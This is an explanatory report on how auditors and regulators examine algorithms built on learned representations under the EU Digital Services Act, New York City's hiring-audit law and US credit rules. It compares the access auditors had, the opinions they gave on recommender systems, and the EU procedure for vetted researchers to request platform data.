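# Legal audits of algorithms that use learned representations: what auditors obtained and found

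## What do audit laws require, and why are learned representations hard to audit?

An audit mandate is a legal duty to let someone outside the team that built an algorithm examine it. Most mandates are recent. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Lenders are subject to older rules. US credit law requires them to give reasons when they turn an applicant down, and public supervisors examine their models.

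Many algorithms covered by these laws use learned representations, which are descriptions of people, texts and videos that no person wrote. The laws use words such as "parameters" and "reasons", which suit rules that a person could write down. Auditing is difficult partly because of this mismatch, but a narrow remit or an auditor paid by the company would weaken an audit of a paper checklist just as much. A useful test of whether learned representations caused an audit to fail is whether an audit of a hand-written rule would have had the same problem.

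### Four kinds of scrutiny

The assurance audit comes from accountancy. An auditor checks documents, internal controls and samples against stated audit criteria (the standard for judging compliance), then gives a formal opinion. The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires this kind of audit. The platform pays for it, gives the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and receives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for auditors, requires a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why. Accountants call a formal refusal to give an opinion a disclaimer of opinion.

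Under these rules, the audit criteria start from benchmarks that the platform supplies. An auditor who has remarks on the benchmarks but finds that the platform meets them returns a "positive with comments" result. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warns that this may let auditor and client settle the standard between them over the years. Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about its algorithms, but they need to test the algorithms themselves only where they have reasonable doubts or judge a test necessary. A recital, the explanatory and non-binding part of an EU law, recommends tests for algorithmic systems generally.

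A behavioural audit feeds a system inputs and studies its outputs. For example, an auditor might submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores. New York City's bias audit also studies outputs, but under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor normally uses historical data on how the tool treated real applicants. The auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

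In a supervisory examination, a public authority uses its legal powers to conduct its own inspection. Bank supervisors have long worked this way. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission or the national regulator can require a very large platform to provide data and explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Terzis and colleagues describe a variant in the UK's Online Safety Act, under which the regulator, Ofcom, can require a report by a "skilled person" whom it has named or approved.

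Researcher access lets academics study questions that neither the company nor the regulator chose. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve "vetted researchers" to receive non-public platform data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, and the measures platforms take against those risks.

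These arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call an independent party hired by the audited organisation an "external auditor", and one it does not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist, a "third-party auditor". Platform audits and New York bias audits both use external auditors. The EU rules try to limit the conflict of interest this creates: the fee may not depend on the result, a firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and it may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. However, a platform may still hire the firm that already audits its accounts. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a large accountancy firm in that position would readily publish a negative report. Their concern would apply equally if the recommender system (the algorithm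 that chooses and orders what a user sees) used a few written rules instead of learned representations.

### From a scorecard to an embedding

Suppose a company scores job applications on five named factors: years of relevant experience, education level, a professional certificate, a skills test and command of a second language. Applicants earn points for each factor, and anyone with 60 or more gets an interview. An applicant who scores 52 can find out exactly where they lost points. An auditor can read the entire rule in a minute and question parts of it, such as whether the job needs a second language.

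A neural network does the same job differently. Software first converts the words of the CV into numbers, which the network passes through many layers of arithmetic. The settings for this arithmetic, called weights, start out random and can number in the millions or billions. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with known outcomes, such as which past applicants the company hired, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. By a late layer, the CV has become a list of perhaps 300 numbers, from which the network computes its score.

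That list is a learned representation, an internal numerical description that a model works out from data, in place of features that people chose and named. A learned representation that is a list of numbers is called an embedding. Two CVs that share almost no words can have nearly the same embedding if the network has learned to predict the same outcome from both. A video platform can also turn each viewer's history and each video into an embedding, then rank highest the videos whose embeddings best match the viewer's. A lender can turn two years of bank transactions into an embedding and use it to predict whether the customer will repay.

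None of the 300 numbers in the embedding has to represent anything a person could name. Suppose the score is *w · z*, a sum of the entries of the embedding *z* weighted by the entries of *w*. Applying the same rotation *R* to both lists changes the entries of every embedding but leaves every applicant's score the same, because (*Rw*) · (*Rz*) = *w · z*. Training on the scores alone therefore need not make entry 17 stand for "experience", and a second training run from a different random start will usually produce a different entry 17. Researchers can sometimes find a combination of entries that tracks a nameable property, but they have to decide which property to look for, and finding one does not show them what else the embedding encodes.

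New York's rule makes nearly the same distinction. It covers techniques in which a computer "at least in part identifies the inputs" and their relative importance, so it excludes a scorecard whose factors and points people set by hand. However, it can cover a simple statistical formula that contains no embedding, so a tool that needs a bias audit may still be one that people can read.

### Why deleting a label does not delete the information

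A proxy is information that stands in for a trait, such as race or sex, that the model was not given. For example, suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a certain line appears on the CVs of 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Someone who sees only that line will be right 80% of the time if they guess A when it is present and B when it is absent.

Add two more lines with the same frequencies, independent of one another within each group, and let the three vote. The majority is right when all three point the right way or when exactly two do:

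0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The guess is now right 89.6% of the time, and with five such lines it would be right 94.2%. Real traits overlap, so each adds less than this, but a CV or viewing history contains far more than five. A company that deletes the "sex" column therefore leaves most of the information about sex in the data.

Scorecards can contain proxies too, often a postcode. With five named factors, an auditor can compare each one with group membership and ask the company to justify it or drop it. An embedding has no such factor to drop, because the traces of group membership may be spread thinly over all 300 entries. A model may also carry information without using it. It may still score men and women alike when an analyst could guess an applicant's sex from its embeddings, so inspecting the embeddings doesn't show whether outcomes differ by group.

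### What each law assumes a company can state

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, including the criteria that are most significant in determining what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform whose feed shows the newest posts from followed accounts can do this in one sentence. In a learned system, people can still state what they themselves decided. Cen and Alur give two examples. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed put five times as much weight on emoji "reactions" as on "likes", and the code that X released showed that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user follows. It is harder to state the most significant criterion when the match between two embeddings determines which of a thousand candidate videos comes first, because that criterion may differ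 between viewers and change with each update. A platform can satisfy a loose reading of the law by listing "your watch history" and "your interactions", but that list would be equally true of very different systems.

The same Act forbids platforms to target advertisements by profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, and to profile users for advertising when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The proxy problem makes the ban on using sensitive data hard to audit. An auditor can confirm that no field called "religion" feeds the advertising system, but the embedding may still encode religion. Other duties do not raise this problem. For example, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and an auditor can open the app to check whether that option exists and whether a user can find it.

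New York City's hiring law requires an impact ratio, which an auditor can calculate without knowing how a learned model works. For each sex and race or ethnicity category, the auditor finds how often the tool selects people, or how often it scores them above the median, and divides that rate by the highest group's rate. The arithmetic is the same for a scorecard and an embedding. The calculation can still fail, mainly because data are missing. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, rules out inferring an applicant's race or sex when the applicant did not give it. The ratio also doesn't show why the groups' rates differ. A scorecard and an embedding can have identical ratios for quite different reasons, and an auditor could read those reasons directly only from the scorecard.

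The legal requirement that is hardest to meet with a learned model comes from credit law. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant the specific principal reasons in a statement called an adverse action notice. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people who face certain fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. A lender using a scorecard can list the factors on which the applicant lost the most points, but if the model uses an embedding, a reason such as "entry 212 was too low" would be accurate without helping the applicant understand the refusal. Lenders can use feature attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs, but whether these methods give the true reasons is disputed.

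### Four levels of access

What an auditor can establish also depends on what the company hands over. The most limited form of access is to documents, such as design papers, policies, internal evaluations and descriptions of the training data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, follow earlier work in calling this "outside-the-box" access. Documents are enough for a scorecard because they contain its rule, but for a learned model they describe how engineers made it. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so even a perfect description of that data does not show how the finished model behaves.

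Queries, or black-box access, let the auditor choose inputs and see outputs without looking inside the system. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the evidence concerns the actual system and the same test still works after engineers rebuild the model. They concede that this access cannot show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

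Data and outcome records show what happened to real people. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. New York's required calculations need only this level of access, and an auditor can complete them without running the tool.

White-box access covers a model's internals, meaning its weights, training code and activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input). With this access, an auditor can search an embedding for traces of a protected trait, which the other levels allow only indirectly. The search takes skill and computing power, and the weights alone don't show whom the system has rejected.

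The European Commission's rules allow platform auditors in the EU to request data, documentation, IT systems and testing environments, as well as staff to explain them. New York's rule does not specify how the auditor should get access to the tool.

### The three regimes compared

The Digital Services Act and New York's Local Law 144 penalise different failures. Failure to comply with the Digital Services Act can bring a fine of up to 6% of yearly worldwide turnover, according to Cen and Alur. Under Local Law 144, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection penalises the use of a tool without an audit or without the required notices. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc. Local Law 144 requires no action when an audit shows a large gap between groups, although the general laws against discrimination still apply.

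| | EU platforms | New York City hiring | US credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who audits** | A firm the platform selects | An independent auditor; the city keeps no approved list | Public supervisors |
| **Who pays** | The platform | The employer or software vendor that commissions the audit | The supervisor |
| **Who sees the result** | Regulators, then the public three months after the audit, according to EUR-Lex | Anyone, as a summary on or linked from the employer's website | Supervisor and lender; applicants see only the reasons for their own refusal |
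| **Sanction** | Up to 6% of yearly worldwide turnover | Up to $500 for a first violation, $500 to $1,500 for later ones | Supervisory orders, penalties and lawsuits by applicants |

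## What did the EU's platform auditors examine and conclude?

Nineteen online platforms and search engines published the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. A second round of 23 reports followed a year later, and companies began to publish the third in late November 2026. The accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG dominate the work. They carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, written for the DSA Observatory, a University of Amsterdam research project. The law gave the auditors access to the code and data of recommender systems. They mostly checked whether the platforms' documents and procedures were in order, and all three firms stated in first-round reports that they gave no assurance on the algorithms.

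### How the auditors worked

Under Article 37 of the Act, the auditor reaches a conclusion on every duty that applies to the platform, then gives one overall opinion. The conclusions and opinion must apply to the whole audit period, usually about a year, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. If the result is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes and, where applicable, a timetable, according to Google's published reply to its second EY audit. A platform can refuse a recommendation but must give reasons.

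Seventeen of the first 19 audits followed ISAE 3000, an international accountancy standard for engagements other than audits of past financial statements, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). The exceptions were the audits of X and of Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describe the five techniques that auditors use under this standard:

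- Inspection means examining records, system settings or samples of code.
- Observation means watching someone else carry out a procedure.
- Inquiry means questioning people who know the system, typically managers.
- Confirmation means getting evidence directly from a third party.
- Re-performance means carrying out a procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit ledgers and approval procedures, which stay the same until someone changes them. A recommender system can behave differently from one week to the next because it learns from new data. However, the list does not rule out a behavioural audit, in which an auditor could open a few hundred test accounts and record what the system shows them.

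Auditors also decide how far to rely on a platform's own checks. In control-based testing, the auditor confirms that an internal control works (for example, that a second engineer approves every change) and then relies on it. In substantive testing, the auditor examines the results directly, perhaps by checking when the platform answered a sample of user complaints. Substantive or mixed testing made up 79.5% of the work in 2024, when many controls were too new to rely on. A year later, no platform's controls over its recommender system were mature enough for control-based testing alone, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

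In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel argues that auditors relied too heavily on the rule that they need to test algorithms only where they have "reasonable doubts". The rule sets a minimum, and outside evidence, such as a regulator's report, can give rise to a reasonable doubt. Researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already published a great deal about the risks of recommender systems, so Holznagel questions whether an auditor could reasonably have had no doubts.

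### The opinions in numbers

Across all duties, KPMG counted 72% positive conclusions in the first round of audits in 2024 and 79% in the second in 2025. "Positive with comments" conclusions fell from 17% to 15%, and negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits platforms itself, including TikTok, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

The three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion on as many as 20% of the duties at a single platform. The averages improve if an auditor withholds its conclusion on a duty that the platform would have failed.

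Overall opinions were much worse. In 2025, 19 of the 23 reports (83%) ended in a negative opinion, compared with 84% in 2024. An earlier article by three KPMG staff, van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, put the 2024 figure at 18 of 19 reports, probably because they counted two reports that the later study lists as having no overall opinion.

Most overall opinions are negative because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose an audit covers 50 duties and a platform has a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it fails none is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so more than 95% of such platforms would receive a negative opinion. In 2025 only Snapchat and Stripchat, an adult live-streaming site, received favourable opinions. Readers can learn very little from a negative overall opinion, because a platform that sent some notices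 late can get the same result as one that ignored a serious risk.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. The table shows KPMG's 2025 figures for seven of them.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks every year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
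| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the recommender's main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users choose between recommender options | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a recommender that does not use profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Keep sensitive data out of ad targeting | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The duty with the most failures is unrelated to learned representations. An auditor can check it by sampling user reports and looking at what the platform sent and when. KPMG lists missing IT controls, incomplete records, immature procedures and samples in which staff had not followed the platform's own rules as causes of negative conclusions in 2024.

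The share of negative conclusions on recommender duties fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024, depending on the duty, to zero in 2025. KPMG attributes the earlier failures to insufficient controls, so the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than recommender systems that are easier to understand. Auditors still commented that many platforms gave too little detail on how they weight and prioritise parameters. The Act requires this information, so this is a large gap for platforms that received favourable conclusions. Learned representations explain only part of the gap, since platforms can always disclose the weights their own staff chose.

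The last four rows of the table cover the duties that depend most on learned models, and none of them has a negative conclusion. Platforms may comply better with these duties, or auditors may lack tests that could reveal a failure. The published accounts of the auditors' methods make the second explanation at least as likely as the first.

### What auditors did with the recommender models

EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender models. Holznagel reports that EY found the main parameters matched those on YouTube's public transparency page. The code of a learned model shows which signals go in, but not how much each one influences a particular viewer's feed. EY's check is therefore evidence that YouTube's list of inputs is accurate, but weak evidence about what the system promotes.

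In the same report, EY wrote that it gave no opinion, conclusion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits, in KPMG's audit of TikTok and in Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn, and calls the clause a white flag. That description may be too harsh, because EY also wrote that it had examined the algorithms as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance, and several duties, such as offering a feed without profiling, do not require an auditor to vouch for a whole ranking system. But for the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, an auditor can hardly judge whether a platform has reduced its recommender's risks without a view on how the recommender operates.

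EY explained the clause by saying that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may introduce "biases of the human programmer". That explanation fits a hand-written program at least as well as a learned one, so the clause looks more like ordinary protection against liability than a sign that the auditors could not assess learned representations.

KPMG had to decide whether TikTok users who selected or changed a recommender option got appropriately different recommendations throughout the audit period. It reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of traditional audits, since a recommender keeps retraining on new data, but the KPMG sentence they quote does not mention retraining. An auditor would lack the same evidence if a platform often revised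 a hand-written rule and kept no complete log. Retraining makes this evidence harder to obtain, because even a full log of engineers' changes would not show how each retrained version behaved.

A platform's outputs can also contradict its description of how its system works. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A researcher found this error using a few new accounts, without any access to the model, though an auditor comparing TikTok's explanations with its documentation could miss it.

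### Three duties at four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that involve learned models. For each platform and duty, they recorded the methods the auditor reported, the evidence it cited, the limits it acknowledged and its conclusion. Facebook and Instagram share a column below because EY's reports on them were nearly identical.

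| | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommender options** | Compared outputs before and after changing the options | Confirmed that users could find and change the options easily | Could not show that the options worked properly throughout the period |
| **No profiling-based ads to minors** | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Withheld a conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
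| **No ad targeting with sensitive data** | Advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | A contract makes the "data controller" responsible for the data in a campaign | A filter blocks ads that contain banned keywords |

EY's before-and-after comparison at YouTube came closer than any of the other auditors' work to a behavioural audit of a recommender. EY concluded that the user's choice influences the main parameters but did not say by how much, so an option that changed one video in a hundred could have passed. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked the options menu, which it could have done in the same way for a feed that showed the newest posts first.

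The ban on profiling-based ads to minors depends on what counts as "reasonable certainty" about a user's age. YouTube estimates age from several sources of data. EY found the estimates reasonably accurate, but its public report gives neither an error rate nor the method it used to reach that finding. EY could have measured the error rate by running the system on accounts whose owners' ages were known, without understanding how the model works. Meta avoided the problem by treating a user's stated age as reasonably certain, so a 13-year-old who enters an adult's birth date counts as an adult. Because this weakness comes from Meta's definition of reasonable certainty, a hand-written rule that used the same definition would also have it.

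Several platforms, including Meta, have stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, and KPMG attributes most of the remaining problems in 2025 to technical errors. Stopping all ads also makes the duty easier to audit, because any ad on a minor's account is a fault and the auditor no longer has to decide whether it got there through profiling.

The TikTok entry in that row should be read with caution. Solarova and colleagues conclude that KPMG did not examine TikTok's ability to determine age, but the conclusion KPMG withheld was on Article 28(1), the general duty to protect minors. The advertising ban is in Article 28(2), which is not on Holznagel's list of the provisions that KPMG skipped.

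Learned representations matter most in the last row because they can act as proxies for sensitive traits. An advertising system could find Catholics through their viewing history even if no menu offers "Catholic" as a target group and a filter rejects the word. Solarova and colleagues make the same objection, that the auditors verified explicit rules but did not measure who saw the ads. EY's reliance on a contract at Meta is weak for another reason, since a contract can establish who is to blame for misuse but not whether misuse occurs. In 2025, auditors' comments on this duty were still about IT controls and procedures for reviewing how platforms process sensitive data.

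Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted it could not verify something, while EY gave the other platforms positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. If that pattern is general, platforms get worse results when their auditors admit what they could not verify.

The comparison has several limits. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, without the confidential annexes that contain detailed technical procedures. They interviewed no auditors and could not check whether auditors had done what they described. They covered only the first round and left out the audits of X, LinkedIn, Snapchat and Pinterest, one of which was the toughest that year. They also propose behavioural audits as the remedy, which may have made them quicker to find fault with documentary methods.

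### Who decided what compliance meant

An auditor needs criteria as well as evidence. Holznagel expected auditors to explain what they took each duty to require. For its criteria in the Facebook audit, EY mostly copied the text of the Act and added Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act leaves terms such as the "most significant" criteria of a recommender undefined, and that platforms' definitions vary considerably. This is close to what Terzis and colleagues warned of, that auditor and client might settle the standard between them.

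Publishing the companies' definitions has some value. Readers learned, for example, that Facebook treats a user as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content at seven violations in a year, and then imposes a geographic block for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. But an auditor who accepts the definition can only check whether Facebook applies its own threshold.

For example, campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep a user's choice of the feed without profiling, but EY did not raise the matter. Holznagel doubts that an option that does not persist satisfies the Act. An auditor could have found the problem by using the apps on a phone for a few minutes, without analysing the recommender's embeddings. Holznagel would also have liked larger tests, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content and recording its responses, as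 evaluators had done under an earlier German law.

Auditors were just as inconsistent on duties that involve no learned model. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audits of eight platforms on the duty to let influencers declare paid content. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

For systemic risks, auditors generally checked whether a platform had followed a procedure. At YouTube, EY inspected the company's scores for the probability and severity of each risk, and the reasons for them. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever questioned those scores or formed its own view of the risks. Albert found the same approach across the 19 first-round reports. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The auditors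 of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to carry one out, but did not say whether any feature launched that year should have had one.

### Opinions withheld during investigations

KPMG found that auditors issued several disclaimers of opinion at each of nine platforms in 2024. Zalando's auditor, for example, disclaimed an opinion on out-of-court dispute settlement because the Commission had not yet published its list of approved bodies. Other auditors in the same position left the duty out or gave a positive conclusion. In 2025, auditors treated several researcher-access duties as not applicable at about half the platforms because the detailed rules took effect only that October.

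Disclaimers on duties the Commission is investigating are much more contentious. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six at TikTok. Both sets included the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accountancy firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating.

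In their defence, the auditors say the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Reasonable assurance is a high standard, and an auditor who knows a regulator may have contrary evidence might not be able to meet it. Albert suspects the auditors also feared professional or legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with their conclusions.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and sees an investigation as a reason to examine a duty more closely. If confidentiality were the concern, the platform could redact the public version of the report. The auditor might have an excuse if the platform had refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel also considers the right against self-incrimination, which the auditors did not raise, and notes that companies have only a very limited version of it.

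Holznagel's argument is stronger. The Commission might hold undisclosed evidence about any duty. An open investigation makes this more likely, but the auditor still has its own evidence. It could at least publish what it tested and found, and explain why it did not reach a conclusion.

Two recent Commission decisions show what the audits missed because of these gaps. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The effect arises when the system keeps recommending videos similar to those a user has already watched, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission concluded TikTok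 had neither adequately assessed this risk nor taken effective measures against it. KPMG had withheld its conclusions on those two duties in 2024. Reading a learned recommender's code would not have shown KPMG which sequences of videos a lonely teenager receives, though test accounts might have. But KPMG could have read TikTok's risk assessment and judged whether it dealt with the problem properly.

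On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta's handling of scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It found that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram. Many of the faults it identified, such as inadequate tools for reporting scams, had little to do with learned representations. Both companies can still contest the findings.

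If EY had approved Meta's risk assessments in 2024, the Commission's finding would now contradict that approval, which auditors wanted to avoid. However, the Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary view, so an auditor who waits for the Commission may give no opinion for several yearly audits.

### How X replaced its auditor

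For the first round, X chose FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm outside the three that did most of the audits. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks, but FTI still gave conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties. It was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, and its 350-page report was the longest of the 19.

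FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not provide it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard and not considering whether leaving the posts up creates risks. FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to preserve the documents behind its risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had created or kept them.

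These were mainly failures of documentation and analysis. FTI did not need to interpret an embedding to find them, and it could have found all of them at a platform that ranked posts with a hand-written rule. FTI was also more explicit about its standards than other auditors were. For instance, it used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language. Holznagel cautions that X may comply less well than other platforms, which would explain some of the difference between FTI's results and those of other auditors.

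X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its formal reply, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then hired BDO for the second round of audits. Of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds by then, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

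In its audit of X, BDO withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, following guidance from the European Contact Group, of which it is a member. According to KPMG, BDO's conclusions on the other duties were all positive, some with comments. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations under way. EY faced the same circumstances at Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion.

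Albert argues that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgement. That motive is an inference from the timing, and the Act does not require a platform to keep the same auditor. Other EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence. Whatever X's motive, FTI's 2024 audit reached specific negative conclusions about X's risk management and BDO's 2025 audit reached none, although BDO had not shown that FTI was wrong. The Commission was still investigating X's compliance with its risk-management duties in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. X paid for the audit and could choose who carried it out, and nothing in this episode depended on learned representations.

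### The 2026 reports

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, noted on 1 December that companies had not yet published all the documents from the third round. The clearest negative finding they describe again comes from FTI, which now audits Pornhub and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that this would push users towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy, but FTI rejected this argument. FTI did not need access to a model to establish the main fact, because a visitor can see whether the site asks for proof of age.

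Companies also have a more definite standard for child safety. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their procedures against them. KPMG had predicted that the guidelines would become the main benchmark for audits of this duty. They make it harder for a platform to use its own convenient definition, although Meta's auditor still has to test the company's claim that it had "fully integrated" them. Future audits will also cover more services, since Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT to its list in August 2026.

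Some of the new figures concern learned systems. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this covered all the AI-generated video on the platform. To assess the automatic labelling, an auditor would need to know how many AI-generated videos it missed and how many ordinary videos it mislabelled. The auditor could estimate both without looking inside the model, by having people check a random sample of videos. In the 2025 round, auditors noted that some platforms' transparency reports omitted accuracy and error rates for automated content moderation.

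## What have regulators and researchers obtained under the EU's data-access rules?

Platforms choose their own auditors under the Digital Services Act, but Article 40 also requires them to give data to regulators, to vetted researchers who need non-public data, and to a wider group of researchers who want public data. The rules for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025. By mid-September 2026 regulators had approved no applications, so no researcher had received ranking scores, experiment results, embeddings or any other non-public data this way. Researchers have obtained public data, though it is often incomplete, and the Commission has fined X partly for failing to provide such data.

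### Three routes to a platform's data

Regulators have the widest access. The Commission can require data and explanations of algorithms, send formal requests for information, and, under Article 69 of the Act, inspect a company's premises and ask for explanations there. According to Peers, a company that does not comply with a final decision risks further fines for each day of delay. These powers apply equally to written rules and neural networks, although examining a neural network takes more skilled staff. Outsiders learn little about what regulators have obtained, because regulators publish conclusions, such as the November 2026 preliminary finding against TikTok's feed, but keep most of the evidence confidential.

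Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform. They can work for a non-profit group instead of a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The platform must respond without undue delay and supply the data in real time where it can, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Platforms used to offer some of this access voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

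Article 40(4) is the route to non-public data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of what a vetted researcher can request: records of what individual users saw and how they reacted, data used to personalise recommendations, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares what happens. The examples do not mention model weights or embeddings, but they are not exhaustive, and data used to personalise recommendations could plausibly include the embedding of a viewer's history.

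### How a vetted request works

Each member state has a regulator for the Act, called a digital services coordinator. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on vetted requests. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had that role for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

A researcher first applies through a portal run by the Commission. The application must show that the applicants meet the conditions for vetted researchers, describe the data and explain why the project needs them. It must also describe the privacy and security risks and how the team will limit them. The researcher can file with the coordinator in their own country, which adds an initial assessment and forwards the application, but the regulator in the platform's home country decides.

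If the home regulator agrees, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand that sets the start and end dates for access and the technical and legal conditions. The regulator publishes an overview on the portal, so other researchers can see what a successful application looks like.

The platform can then ask for an amendment on two grounds: that it does not have access to the data, or that handing them over would create significant vulnerabilities for its security or confidential information. If it disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

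| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to issue a reasoned request | Home regulator | 80 working days, longer in justified cases |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Home regulator | 15 days |
| Propose mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
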